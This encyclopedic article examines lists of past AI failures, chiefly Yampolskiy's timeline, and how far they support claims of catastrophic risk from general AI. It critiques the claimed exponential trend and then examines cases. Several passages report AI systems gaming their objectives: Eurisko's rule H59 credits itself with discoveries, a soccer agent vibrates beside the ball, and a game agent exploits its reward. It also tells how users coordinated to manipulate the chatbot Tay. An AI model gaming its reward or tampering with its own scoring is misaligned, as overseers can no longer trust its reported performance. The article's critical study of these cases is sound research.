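# Lists of past AI failures as evidence of risk from general AI

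## Narrow AI, general AI and the first lists of failures

Lists of AI failures record events in which an artificial intelligence system did not do what its makers intended, such as a chatbot becoming abusive or a game-playing program collecting points without playing the game. Between 2015 and 2019, several researchers published such lists in journals and on forums and blogs. Some of them also argued that if today's limited systems fail in these ways, a machine as capable as a person in most fields could fail catastrophically, causing human extinction or the permanent loss of human control. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has made this argument most directly.

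### Narrow AI, general AI, superintelligence

A narrow AI is a system built for one task or domain that cannot switch to another without substantial redesign. An email spam filter, for example, can sort messages but cannot plan a journey. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016) made the same distinction in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, noting that IBM's chess computer Deep Blue cannot sort mail and that IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, cannot drive a car. (The second author, listed as "M. S. Spellchecker" of Microsoft, is evidently a joke.) *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) adds a practical test based on small changes to the setting or task, after which a narrow system typically needs a human to reprogram or reconfigure it before it works as well as it did.

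General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a system that can work in most domains at about human level or above. People are the usual comparison. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker point out that an average adult can work as a cook, a driver or a babysitter, with some teaching between jobs but no redesign. The comparison is a bit loose because humans are not fully general, as *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) argues, and a human-level machine might not be able to learn everything. This matters little for the lists, since a machine with the range of an ordinary employee would already be far more general than the systems they cover.

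Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. A chess program on a phone can beat any grandmaster, but only at chess. A superintelligence would have a similar advantage in medicine, engineering and persuasion too. Scott and Yampolskiy (2019), in *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, would also count a machine that simply thinks many times faster than the smartest human. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) uses a stricter definition, requiring the machine to outperform humanity's collective expertise.

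These distinctions matter because the failures on record came from narrow systems, while the feared catastrophe would come from general ones. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker write that when a narrow system fails, the damage resembles that of an ordinary computer security failure, in which someone loses money or privacy, or perhaps a life. When a superintelligent system fails, they write, everyone may lose everything, with no second chance. Some lessons from narrow systems may still apply to general ones, but past failures can't show how much harm a general system would do. Similarly, bicycle accidents can teach us that brakes wear out and riders get tired, which is relevant to aircraft, but we can't use them to estimate how many people die in a plane crash.

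The argument also has a second gap, because it often starts with general AI and ends with superintelligence. In their abstract, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker write that failures of general AI have "a fundamentally different impact", but the example in their next sentence is a superintelligent system. Scott and Yampolskiy treat it as fairly uncontroversial that general AI leads to superintelligence. Perhaps it does, but it isn't obvious that a general AI with the abilities of a competent office clerk could end the world by making a mistake. The step from general AI to superintelligence therefore needs a separate argument, which lists of past failures don't provide.

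The line between narrow and general AI has blurred since the lists came out. Until very recently, as *Generative AI vs. AGI* notes, every AI system in practical use was plainly narrow, and no serious researcher claimed otherwise. The large language models behind current chatbots are not plainly narrow, because the same model can translate a letter, write software and explain a contract without being redesigned. *Keep the Future Human* accordingly places "general-purpose AI" between narrow AI and the stronger grades of AGI. The early lists cover only the very beginning of this change. Scott and Yampolskiy mention GPT-2, a text generator from OpenAI, because they were interested in OpenAI's worry that it was too good to release.

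### Why people started collecting

For years, critics dismissed public warnings about losing control of AI as science fiction. In 2009 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a leading scientific society in the field, reviewed such concerns and said it was "overall skeptical of the radical views expressed by futurists and science-fiction authors". *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) quotes that verdict and many ruder ones, including "technopanic", "Terminator-like fantasies" and "nerd Apocalypse". The best-remembered dismissal came on 9 March 2016, when Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu, told a conference in San Francisco that "worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars", as Higginbotham (2016) reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*.

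The literature on AI risk had given critics some grounds for doubt. Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, tried to move beyond film plots and called the robot that becomes self-aware and rebels "probably the least likely path" to danger. His taxonomy has eight categories, which combine four causes (someone's deliberate act, a mistake, the system's surroundings, and the system's own self-modification) with two stages, before and after the system goes into use. The scheme is sensible, but most of its examples are conjecture. One category includes an AI decoded from an extraterrestrial radio signal. In another, a hacker changes a plus to a minus in a system's goal, and a program for curing cancer starts trying to cause it. One of the few real events is Watson's swearing, which it picked up from bad data. By Yampolskiy's own account, critics replied that such dangers depend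 on how people build the machine and may never appear.

Cases that had already happened were harder to dismiss. The 2018 forum post *The many ways AIs behave badly* describes its examples as cases of current agents misbehaving, "not theoretical arguments about what might happen with a future superintelligence". The news also supplied cases. About two weeks after Ng's remark, Microsoft's chatbot Tay began posting racist messages within hours of its launch on Twitter, and by the start of July newspapers were reporting a fatal crash of a car that was driving itself. Yampolskiy had put both on a timeline by the autumn.

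The lists also had a scientific motive. One objection in Yampolskiy's survey is that nobody can do safety research yet, because there is no superintelligent AI to run experiments on. Small failures of existing systems gave researchers something to study in the meantime.

The cases refute the crude idea that trouble with AI exists only in fiction, but they answer less of the criticism than the collectors may have hoped. Ng's doubt was about timing. He had not claimed that AI never goes wrong, and he granted that robots might some day be intelligent enough to worry about. He had no objection to other people sitting on committees on the subject. The 2009 panel doubted that machines would ever design their own successors in an "intelligence explosion", or that people would lose control of them on a large scale. Tay and a car crash do little to weaken either Ng's doubt or the panel's.

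### The compilations, 2015 to 2020

- July 2015: the researcher Stuart Armstrong posted *Examples of AI's behaving badly* on LessWrong, a discussion forum where AI risk is a regular subject.
- October 2016: Yampolskiy and Spellchecker published a timeline with sixteen dated entries, drawn largely from press reports, which Yampolskiy (2018), in *Predicting future AI failures from historic examples*, enlarged for the journal *Foresight* (online in November 2018, in print in March 2019).
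- March 2018: Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, told 32 anecdotes, chosen from 90 submissions, about programs that breed and mutate candidate solutions and had surprised the people running them.
- April 2018: Krakovna (2018), in *Specification gaming examples in AI*, merged several scattered lists into one public master list, initially of 30 cases, in which a system met the letter of its objective and missed the point.
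- July 2019: Scott and Yampolskiy proposed a scheme for classifying failures, and tried it out on several dozen recent ones.
- November 2020: McGregor (2020), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, presented the AI Incident Database, a searchable archive that already held more than 1,000 reports of real-world harm.

These compilations draw on one another. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker cite Armstrong's post as a source of examples. Krakovna drew on Lehman and colleagues, as did Scott and Yampolskiy. McGregor thanks Yampolskiy for submitting incidents and credits him with the database's incident number 1. Armstrong's post and the 2016 paper both include a simulated soccer player that was rewarded for each touch of the ball, and so learned to stand next to it and vibrate. Anyone who treats the lists as independent will count some events two or three times.

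### Warning, teaching, predicting

People have used these lists to warn, to teach engineers, and to support a prediction about general AI. The evidence has to show something different for each use.

One real case, typical or not, is enough for a warning because it shows that a failure can happen. Armstrong offered his examples only "to motivate thought" about how AI could misbehave. Scott and Yampolskiy expected some colleagues to accuse them of scaremongering, and answered with William Bogard's claim, from his book on the Bhopal chemical disaster, that the public has a right to know the worst that a hazardous technology might do and to take part in decisions about it. Documented failures also fit the advice Yampolskiy passes on for talking to general audiences, which is to mention other technological risks and avoid science fiction and overly vivid disasters. The cases must be true, however,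 and readers of Armstrong's post soon doubted a few of them.

Teaching requires more detail, because an engineer has to know why the system failed. Lehman and colleagues draw practical lessons from their anecdotes. Researchers should distrust their own ability to specify what they want, look for loopholes as an opponent would, and regularly watch what simulated solutions do instead of trusting their scores. McGregor gives the example of an engineer building a self-driving car who reads about a camera system in China that publicly shamed a woman for jaywalking after it detected her photograph on the side of a bus. The engineer learns that a system can mistake pictures of people for real people, and adds some to the safety tests. This lesson is useful however rare the mistake was, so a list can teach engineers a good deal even if it is lopsided.

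The lopsidedness matters more when lawmakers are the ones learning from past failures, because a legislature that has read only about chatbots will write rules for chatbots. Codes of ethics, regulations and laws often grow out of past failings. The University of Oxford's *When AI Goes Bad* argues that the choice of which events to class as failings can therefore shape the rules that follow.

Prediction is the most demanding use of the lists. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker wrote that "the failures of today's narrow domain AIs are just a warning" and that once general AI arrives, "hurt feelings will be the least of our concerns". Despite the word "warning", this is a forecast, because they expect failures to become more frequent and more serious as AI becomes more capable. The 2018 version even has "predicting" in its title. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) cited the same timelines as "empirical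 evidence" in a discussion of whether people can control advanced AI at all.

The forecast comes in several strengths. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker generalise from their list to the rule that an AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X. From this they predict that joke-writing software will sometimes not be funny, and that AI doctors will misdiagnose some patients in ways a human doctor would not. Hardly anyone would dispute these predictions, which come close to saying that software has bugs. The claim that failures will grow steadily worse is much stronger, and the claim that a single failure of a general AI could be the last one is stronger still. A list long enough to establish that AI systems will sometimes fail may provide no evidence that a failure could be catastrophic.

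A shared cause could connect failures of narrow AI to failures of general AI. Scott and Yampolskiy hold that a software failure is instructive to the extent that the system was applying intelligence, even in the narrowest sense, since the same application could extend to a more powerful AI. Whether it would extend depends on why the system failed. If a program failed because its designers rewarded the wrong thing, as with the vibrating soccer player, designers of a general AI might make the same mistake, and a more capable machine might exploit it more thoroughly. A failure caused by a typing error in the code is much weaker evidence about general AI in particular.

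Sceptics also reason from the record. Yampolskiy repeats one sceptic's argument that machines have never killed millions of people and so, by induction, never will. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had picked this out as a remark its speaker would regret. Yampolskiy thinks the argument is too weak to need a reply, and he is right that a record without a catastrophe cannot rule one out. But his own list contains no catastrophe either, so it calls for the same caution. To predict a large failure from small ones, a forecaster would have to know how the cases were found, whether their causes persist in more capable systems, and how many systems ran without trouble in the same years. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker don't count the systems that ran without trouble, and say only that "it is harder to find examples of AIs that don't fail".

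## Timelines of AI failures drawn from press and research reports

Yampolskiy's timeline is closer to a historical record than the other lists because every entry has a year. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker write that the timeline "has an exponential trend". If the trend is real, it supports their forecast that failures will become more frequent and more serious as AI improves. Whether it is real depends on how the cases got onto the list.

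### Sources and rules

Twelve of the sixteen entries in the 2016 version cite online journalism, from *Time* and the *Los Angeles Times* to the gaming site Kotaku. One of these citations is mistaken, as the note for the 2010 stock market crash links to an article about software that predicts crime. Of the other four entries, two cite Wikipedia, one a Google blog post, and one a research paper. Yampolskiy also thanks his Facebook and Twitter contacts for supplying examples.

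The list includes only cases that meet three criteria. First, the failure must be one of "intended intelligence", meaning that the system failed at the task its designers wanted it to perform intelligently. A photo tagger that mislabels a face qualifies, but one that crashes because of a typo in its code doesn't. Second, the case must be the first of its kind. Third, the failure must not have been caused on purpose, by hacking or otherwise.

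The rules are reasonable, but Yampolskiy and Spellchecker don't apply them consistently. They exclude early deaths involving industrial robots, citing the case of factory worker Kenji Urada in a footnote, because those accidents had little to do with the machines' intelligence. Yet one of their 2015 entries is a robot that grabbed and killed a man in a car factory. By their own reasoning, that entry should be excluded too. Even if such deaths counted, the first-occurrence rule would require a much older one, and Scott and Yampolskiy cite an operator killed in 1984 by a 2,500-pound robot that came up behind him.

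### The entries from 1959 to 2016

The timeline begins in 1959 with the General Problem Solver, an early program that couldn't solve real-world problems. In 1982 software designed to make discoveries found a way to cheat, and in 1983 an early-warning system falsely reported a nuclear attack. The next entry is from 2010, when trading software caused a "trillion dollar flash crash". In 2011 a digital assistant, told to "call me an ambulance", began calling its user Ambulance. In 2013 image-recognition networks identified nonexistent objects in pictures of noise.

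The entries become more frequent from 2015. For that year, the list has inappropriate automatic email replies, the robot in the car factory, photo software that labelled black people as gorillas, and a filter that let adult content through. For 2016, it has a racially biased tool for predicting reoffending, computer-controlled video game characters that designed superweapons, a patrol robot that collided with a child, a Go program that lost a game, a fatal self-driving car crash, and the chatbot Tay. These one-line descriptions vary in accuracy, but the claim about a trend depends mainly on the dates.

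### The *Foresight* version and the 2020 version

The version that Yampolskiy published in *Foresight* is much longer, with several dozen failures by Scott and Yampolskiy's description. It continues past 2016 and adds expert systems (programs that apply rules taken from human specialists), admissions software, bias in hiring and against certain names, and home assistants. In one later case, an Amazon Echo, a speaker that runs the Alexa assistant, began playing loud music in an empty German apartment one night in November 2017. Police broke in, turned it off and changed the lock, according to TechRepublic's *The 10 biggest AI failures of 2017*, and the resident received a large locksmith's bill.

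The journal's abstract calls the paper "a first attempt to assemble a public data set of AI failures". This slightly overstates its novelty, since Armstrong's and Krakovna's lists were already online, though neither was a timeline.

The longer list also follows the rules less closely. It cites The DAO, an investment fund that ran on computer code on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network. In 2016 someone used a loophole in the code to deliberately drain about $60 million, according to Forbes' *Ethereum's DAO Hacking Shows That Coders Are Not Infallible* (2016). The rule against intentional causes should exclude this case. It is also hard to say what intelligence failed, because the code carried out its terms as written.

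In July 2020 Yampolskiy published the timeline again for a general audience, in Mind Matters' *AI Will Fail, Like Everything Else, Eventually*. This version has only twenty entries, and none is later than 2016, so it looks like an older draft of the *Foresight* list. It keeps the original sixteen and adds four:

- a story-writing program from 1977 that produced the "wrong" stories for lack of common sense
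- a medical system from 2015 that classed patients with asthma as lower risk
- a game-playing agent from 2016 that exploited its reward signal to win without completing the course
- a beauty contest from 2016 in which an AI judge rated dark-skinned contestants lower.

The 2020 text also explains the first rule more fully, saying that it excludes "bugs in code or mistakes in design". The game-playing agent is hard to reconcile with that rule, because its designers made a mistake in design when they chose a reward that didn't match what they wanted.

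### Is the trend exponential?

| Year | Entries in the 2016 version | Entries in the 2020 version |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 1 | 1 |
| 1977 | 0 | 1 |
| 1982 | 1 | 1 |
| 1983 | 1 | 1 |
| 1984–2009 | 0 | 0 |
| 2010 | 1 | 1 |
| 2011 | 1 | 1 |
| 2013 | 1 | 1 |
| 2015 | 4 | 5 |
| 2016 | 6 | 8 |
| 2017–2020 | not covered | 0 |
| Total | 16 | 20 |

Ten of the sixteen original entries, and thirteen of the later twenty, fall in 2015 and 2016.

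A quantity that grows exponentially always takes the same time to double. The running total of entries in the 2016 version took 23 years to go from one to two and another 28 to go from two to four. It then passed eight within five years and reached sixteen a year later. The exponential curve that best fits the sixteen dates (by maximum likelihood, a standard statistical method) doubles about every six and a half years. That curve would put about seven entries between 1984 and 2009, where the timeline has none, and about three in 2015 and 2016, where it has ten. The timeline has a long, nearly empty stretch followed by a jump, so it isn't strictly exponential.

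Yampolskiy and Spellchecker may have meant "exponential" loosely, for anything that rises sharply at the end. The 2020 version doesn't fit even that reading well, because 2017 to 2020 are blank and should be the fullest years on the list if failures were multiplying. AI didn't stop failing in January 2017. Scott and Yampolskiy took nearly all their examples from 2016 to 2019, and decided that chronological order "would not be illuminating" for cases so close together. The blank years at the end of the 2020 version show only that Yampolskiy hadn't added to it, and the blank years from 1984 to 2009 could have a similar explanation.

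The bunching of cases in recent years doesn't show whether failures are becoming more frequent. A list would consist mostly of recent cases if failures doubled every year or two, but also if its compiler mainly remembered recent news.

By 2019 the claim had also grown. Scott and Yampolskiy describe the *Foresight* timeline as having "highlighted an exponentially increasing frequency and severity". The timeline can't show a trend in severity without a severity scale that is also applied to the cases its rules exclude. The only entries in the 2016 version that involve physical injury or death (the factory robot, the patrol robot and the car) date from 2015 and 2016, but the rules exclude the early robot deaths. Also missing are the Therac-25 accidents of the 1980s, in which a radiation therapy machine gave patients overdoses, though Scott and Yampolskiy include them in their own collection.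 The entry that came nearest to a catastrophe is arguably the false nuclear alarm of 1983, while the 2016 entries include a lost board game.

### What else could produce the curve

A failure reaches a list like this only if someone is using an AI system, the system fails, and the compiler hears about it. Roughly:

entries = uses of AI × failures per use × share of failures that reach the compiler

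The forecast that more capable systems will fail more often concerns the failure rate, but the list would also grow faster if AI were used more or if the compiler heard of a larger share of the failures. Suppose that the use of AI grows tenfold, that systems become twice as reliable, and that the compiler hears of a share four times as large. The list would then grow twentyfold even though each system had become safer. This calculation treats every failure as a possible entry, which the first-occurrence rule doesn't allow.

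The use of AI grew. In 2016 Yampolskiy and Spellchecker predicted that failures would increase in proportion to AI's capability. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) instead linked more common accidents to growing "capability and ubiquity". That is a better account, because wider use means more systems that can go wrong. A rise in accidents that comes from wider use is not evidence that a more capable machine is more likely to fail, though a regulator might care more about the total than about the rate.

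Press interest is harder to measure, but by 2016 AI failures had become a subject for year-end lists. TechRepublic's *Top 10 AI failures of 2016* (2016) drew partly on Yampolskiy's paper and includes all six of the timeline's 2016 entries. It also lists the beauty contest, with a comment from Yampolskiy ("Beauty is in the pattern recognizer"). The contest later appeared in the timeline, which may therefore have borrowed from the press as well. Synced's *2017 in Review* (2017) listed ten failures the following year, and Tech.co has since kept a running list, *AI Gone Wrong*.

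Anyone compiling a timeline in those years could therefore find ready-made lists of recent failures, but probably nothing similar for 1995. These lists can't be used to measure growth in failures, because a top ten has ten entries every year. TechRepublic's top ten for 2017 included a system for predicting the Kentucky Derby. It had named the top four horses in order in 2016, but identified only two of the four in 2017.

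The sources of the 2016 timeline change at about the point where the curve starts to rise steeply. Of the ten entries for 2015 and 2016, nine cite news stories and the tenth cites Google's blog. The three entries from before 2010 cite two Wikipedia articles and a journalist's profile of the cheating program. An old failure had to be famous enough for someone to write it up as history, but a recent one could be included if a friend on Facebook had seen a news story about it. Yampolskiy later added a 1977 story-writing program from a conference paper, and the research literature of the 1980s and 1990s presumably contains many more programs that didn't work.

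The word "AI" has also changed its meaning. Scott and Yampolskiy quote John McCarthy, a founder of the field, as saying "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI any more." Software that was considered AI when it failed may therefore not look like AI to someone compiling a list decades later. Scott and Yampolskiy also point out that far fewer companies call their products AI during an "AI winter", a period when money and enthusiasm for the field are scarce. In a boom, companies use the label much more freely. Both effects leave timelines with fewer old cases and more new ones.

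In the 2020 version of the timeline, Yampolskiy also mentions AI winters but interprets them differently. He suggests that the list implicitly points to them, presumably because less AI would mean fewer failures. AI winters can't explain the whole gap, because the same article opens with a separate list of AI's successes, including a driverless-car challenge in 2004, Honda's walking robot in 2005 and a program that played perfect checkers in 2007. It would be strange if AI had three notable successes in those years but no failures worth recording.

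### Why first occurrences can't show frequency

Even a perfect search wouldn't establish the trend, because the first-occurrence rule excludes the repeat failures needed to measure frequency. The timeline includes the first fatal crash of a self-driving car but no later ones, so its 2016 entry would be the same whether such crashes became a thousand times more common or stopped altogether. TechRepublic's 2016 list mentions other deaths linked to Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, including one in China, though it adds that none could be tied directly to a failure of the AI. The rule would have excluded these deaths even if the link had been certain.

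The timeline counts new kinds of failure, and the number of kinds depends on how finely someone divides them. The 2020 version has separate entries for photo software that insulted black people, a crime-prediction tool that was biased against them and a beauty-judging program that marked down dark skin. Someone who saw these as one kind, racial bias in software, would keep only the first and remove two entries from 2016. The admissions software in the *Foresight* list might replace even that one, because the best-known case, at a London medical school, dates from the 1980s. The Go entry, by contrast, counts as new only because its description is so narrow. Go programs had been losing to people for decades, but the one that lost in 2016 was "world champion-level".

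The timeline may mostly be tracking the launch of new types of AI product. Each type brings its own first failure, however reliable it is, and nobody could record the first failure of an automatic email writer or a shopping-mall patrol robot until somebody had built one. A defender of the timeline could reply that in many searches the new kinds run out, as when a naturalist who keeps visiting the same wood finds fewer new beetles each year. If new kinds of AI failure instead keep arriving faster, AI may be becoming dangerous in more ways. This argument has some merit, but the most likely reason is that people keep putting AI to new uses.

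A list of first occurrences should lean towards older cases, since the first case of any kind of failure is the oldest. When most of the entries come from the last two years, either most kinds of failure are new or the compiler hasn't found the older examples. The factory robot suggests that missed examples are at least part of the explanation.

### A list that could go on almost forever

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker concede much of this. Directly below the timeline, they write that the list "could be grown almost infinitely" depending on what one includes. They add that, on the most extreme reading, any program containing an "if statement" (an instruction that runs only if a condition holds) is a narrow AI, and all its bugs are AI failures.

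In their next paragraph, they also name six everyday failures that are not on the timeline: spam filters that block important emails, GPS units that give faulty directions, machine translation that garbles the meaning, autocorrect that picks the wrong word, biometric systems that misidentify people, and transcription software that mishears. Each must have happened for a first time, and all six technologies were in use well before 2010. Adding them would raise the number of entries before 2010 from three to nine, compared with thirteen from 2010 onwards. This would fill much of the empty stretch and remove much of the apparent explosion.

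If a list of failures can be extended almost indefinitely, its pattern over time depends on where the compiler stops, so it cannot support the claim about a trend. Each well-documented entry still shows that a kind of failure exists and had appeared by a certain date. The timeline shows that by 2016 image software could give people grossly offensive labels and a chatbot could become abusive in public.

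Calculating a failure rate requires counting attempts as well as failures. One item on Tech.co's running list gives such a rate. Saturn, a financial technology firm, asked 18 popular AI models 121 financial questions, and models including ChatGPT and Claude gave inaccurate advice 57% of the time. The rate covers only that set of questions, but asking next year's models the same questions would show whether it had gone up or down.

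## What happened in the cases on the timeline

An entry on Yampolskiy and Spellchecker's timeline shows that a kind of failure exists only if its one-line description is true. Longer accounts by programmers, regulators and accident investigators cover many of the events and confirm that nearly all of them happened. They also show that a few had little to do with AI, and that several others don't meet the list's own criteria. Those criteria require that the failure be in the intelligence the system was meant to have, that it be the first of its kind, and that nobody caused it deliberately.

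### Eurisko

The 1982 entry describes software that was supposed to make discoveries and "discovered how to cheat instead". The program was Eurisko, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote at Stanford University. Eurisko used heuristics, rules of thumb such as "if an operation has often been useful, try a more general version of it", and could apply them to invent new heuristics. It kept a record of each concept and rule, including a score for its worth and the name of its creator.

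Lenat's 1983 paper *EURISKO* describes how one of the program's rules, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999, almost the highest possible. Lenat and his colleagues were excited but couldn't see what made the rule so good. After watching it closely, they found that whenever Eurisko made a promising conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

H59 got its score by altering the records that the score depended on, without discovering anything. Researchers now call this reward tampering. The problem was hard to fix because Eurisko's rules could change any of its code, including any safeguard Lenat might add. He eventually protected a small part of the code from changes by the rest of the program. Eurisko also created a rule that all machine-made rules were terrible and should be deleted. This bug fixed itself because the rule was among the first that Eurisko deleted.

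Yampolskiy and Spellchecker's source is a journalist's profile of the program, Johnson's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984). Johnson writes that the rule had, in effect, learned to cheat, but the word "instead" is wrong, because Eurisko also made plenty of discoveries. In 1981 it designed a fleet of 96 mostly slow, heavily armoured ships that won the US championship of a war game called Traveller. The organisers changed the rules, and Eurisko won again in 1982. Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit for the first win and Eurisko about 40%.

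Some of those discoveries were loopholes. In Traveller, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit still left enough people to run the ship. Lenat didn't mind, because he wanted to win the tournament. An exploit counted as a bug only when it worked on Eurisko's own scoring rather than on the game's rules.

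The case meets all three rules, although the date may be a guess. Neither Lenat nor Johnson says when H59 appeared, though Lenat calls it one of the first heuristics the program made. Someone may still be able to check the date in the original code, which was found in the archives of Stanford's AI laboratory after Lenat's death in 2023, according to LessWrong.

### The Soviet false alarm

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, an alarm went off in a bunker south of Moscow where Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command. A Soviet satellite had signalled the launch of an American missile, and then signalled four more. Petrov decided that the alarm was false because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles. Ground radar showed no sign of an attack, according to an account in the AI Incident Database.

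The likely cause was sunlight. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, worked out that the satellite, the sun and a missile field in Montana were in line at that moment. The satellite viewed the field from a very low angle so that the atmosphere would absorb stray sunlight. Near the equinox, however, high clouds could reflect sunlight straight into its sensors. This is a reconstruction, but the Soviet Union apparently began using a backup satellite with a different viewing angle the next year, which fits the explanation.

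The alarm was a failure of intended intelligence, since the system's designers were proud that computers, not people, assessed the signals. The same database account mentions an earlier failure of this kind, in 1960, when an American early-warning radar mistook the rising moon for a Soviet missile. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker could reply that a satellite isn't a radar, but distinctions that narrow would make almost any failure a first.

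The popular story that Petrov personally prevented a nuclear war is probably exaggerated. At least three levels of command stood between him and a decision to act, and the Soviet Union had organised its forces to retaliate after nuclear explosions on its own soil, not to launch on a satellite's warning. Its leaders would probably have done no more than issue a preliminary command to ready the forces. Petrov still made a brave and correct call, and he couldn't know what would follow if he got it wrong. His superiors praised him, then interrogated and reprimanded him for errors in his logbook, according to Sweeney (2022), *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*. Petrov believed that the investigators wanted a scapegoat because the alternative was to admit that the authorities had rushed a flawed system into service.

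### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by nearly 1,000 points, and about $1 trillion of market value briefly vanished, as CNNMoney (2010) reported. Some shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker blame "complex AI stock trading software".

The official report, from the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), describes a simpler program, which a mutual fund company used to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts. These contracts are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. According to the passages that TraderPlanet quotes, they were worth about $4.1 billion. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. If traders had exchanged 100,000 contracts in the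 last minute, the program was set to sell 9,000 in the next.

High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, were among the first buyers. As trading volume rose, the program sold faster. Buyers ran out, first for the E-Mini contracts and then for individual shares.

The selling program followed a short instruction that a person had chosen, so it is hard to call the program complex or to say that its intelligence failed. The market was already nervous about European debt. Chilton (2010) concluded in *Crash Cart*, a statement he made as a CFTC commissioner, that "there was no one culprit".

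The rule against deliberate causes raises another problem. Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London, was deliberately manipulating the market by placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel, a practice known as spoofing. His orders made up 20 to 29% of the sell side of the E-Mini order book, according to Hedgeweek's summary of a court order. The CFTC announced in *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) that Sarao had admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance in the market that day.

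It is still unclear how much his trades contributed to the crash. Critics, including the exchange, had disputed the regulators' first explanation, and Fortune (2016) reported that wider circumstances also played a major part. When a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) still said only that his trades "may have contributed". But police had arrested him in April 2015, well over a year before the timeline came out, so Yampolskiy and Spellchecker could have known that the crash had a possible deliberate cause.

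The timeline's footnote for the crash wouldn't have helped a reader find this out. It links to an article on sentencing software, which is also the link given for the 2016 entry on predicting reoffending. This looks like a copying error, because the paper's introduction has a working reference for the crash.

### Deaths at Volkswagen and in a Tesla

One of the 2015 entries, "A robot for grabbing auto parts grabbed and killed a man," is literally true. In June 2015, a 22-year-old contractor was helping to set up a robot at Volkswagen's plant in Baunatal, Germany, when it grabbed him and crushed him against a metal plate. A company spokesman told reporters that early findings pointed to human error rather than a fault in the robot.

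Volkswagen had an obvious interest in saying so. But even if the robot did malfunction, it was a machine that carried out programmed movements in an area normally closed to people. It wasn't supposed to recognise a person or decide what to pick up, so its intelligence had little to do with the death.

The fatal car crash of 2016 is a better case, but describing it as "Self driving car had a deadly accident" is misleading. On 7 May 2016 Joshua Brown was driving a Tesla Model S near Williston, Florida, with Autopilot switched on. Autopilot could steer and keep the car's distance from other traffic, but the driver had to keep watching the road. A truck turned left across the highway, and the car went under its trailer without braking.

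In 2017, the US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the truck driver had failed to give way, and that Brown had relied too much on the automation and stopped paying attention. The board also criticised Tesla's design for letting drivers disengage from driving for long periods and use Autopilot in ways that went against the company's guidance. The system didn't identify the truck crossing the car's path, and Tesla hadn't designed it to identify crossing trucks.

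Whether this was a failure of intended intelligence depends on what the system was meant to do. It failed badly if it was meant to drive the car, but if it was meant to help an attentive driver on a road without cross traffic, the failure lay partly in Tesla's decision to let people use it elsewhere. The crash may not have been the first of its kind, since a driver in China had died in January 2016 in a Tesla that his family said was on Autopilot. The case shows that people stop watching a system that usually works, which the timeline's seven-word entry doesn't mention.

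### Tay

Microsoft launched the chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and took it offline after about 16 hours. By then it had denied the Holocaust and praised Hitler, as Techseen's *6 goof-ups that show AI is still in its diapers* (2017) recounts. The timeline's description, that Tay "became verbally abusive", is true but leaves out the users' role.

Two days after the launch Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice president, apologised and said that a group of people had exploited a weakness in Tay in a coordinated attack. He also accepted that Microsoft had made a critical oversight in not preparing for the attack. Tay posted some of the worst messages because users told it to repeat what they wrote.

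The rule against deliberate causes excludes Tay, probably the most famous case on the list, but the problem may lie more with the rule than with the example. Anyone who releases a chatbot to the public has to expect hostile users, just as anyone who makes a spam filter has to expect spam, so a chatbot that behaves well only when everyone is nice to it doesn't work. But if provoked failures count, the list should include many more of them, and it would also have to separate what the machine did unprompted from what people made it do.

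### The superweapons in Elite Dangerous

The least accurate entry on the timeline is "Game NPCs designed unauthorized superweapons". NPCs, or non-player characters, are game characters controlled by the computer. The game was *Elite: Dangerous*, a space simulation from the British company Frontier Developments. In late May 2016, an update made the computer-controlled ships tougher and gave some of them modified weapons. Players soon met ships that could destroy them almost instantly.

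Frontier's first explanation, in its *NPC AI update*, was easy to misread. It blamed "some form of networking issue" for letting the NPC AI "merge weapon stats", and a reader who missed the words "networking issue" could easily think the AI had designed the weapons. Frontier added that it didn't think the AI had "become sentient in a Skynet-style uprising", a reference to the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. The Kotaku article that Yampolskiy and Spellchecker cite was headlined "Elite's AI Created Super Weapons and Started Hunting Players. Skynet is Here".

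Allen (2016), the programmer who made the mistake, gave the full explanation in *2.1 Discussion on AI weapon spam "rate of fire" bug*. Every weapon in the game had 40 to 50 values, such as its range and rate of fire. The program found these values through a pointer, which stored their location in the computer's memory. When a computer-controlled ship moved out of one player's range, another player's machine took control of it. During some of these handovers, a weapon's pointer ended up pointing to another weapon's values.

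A railgun could fire 12 shots at once because it was using the values of a kind of shotgun. A huge plasma cannon fired every time the screen refreshed, as if it were a continuous laser beam. Players' own weapons never had this problem because, as Allen noted, players can't move out of range of their own ships, so control of those ships never passes to another machine.

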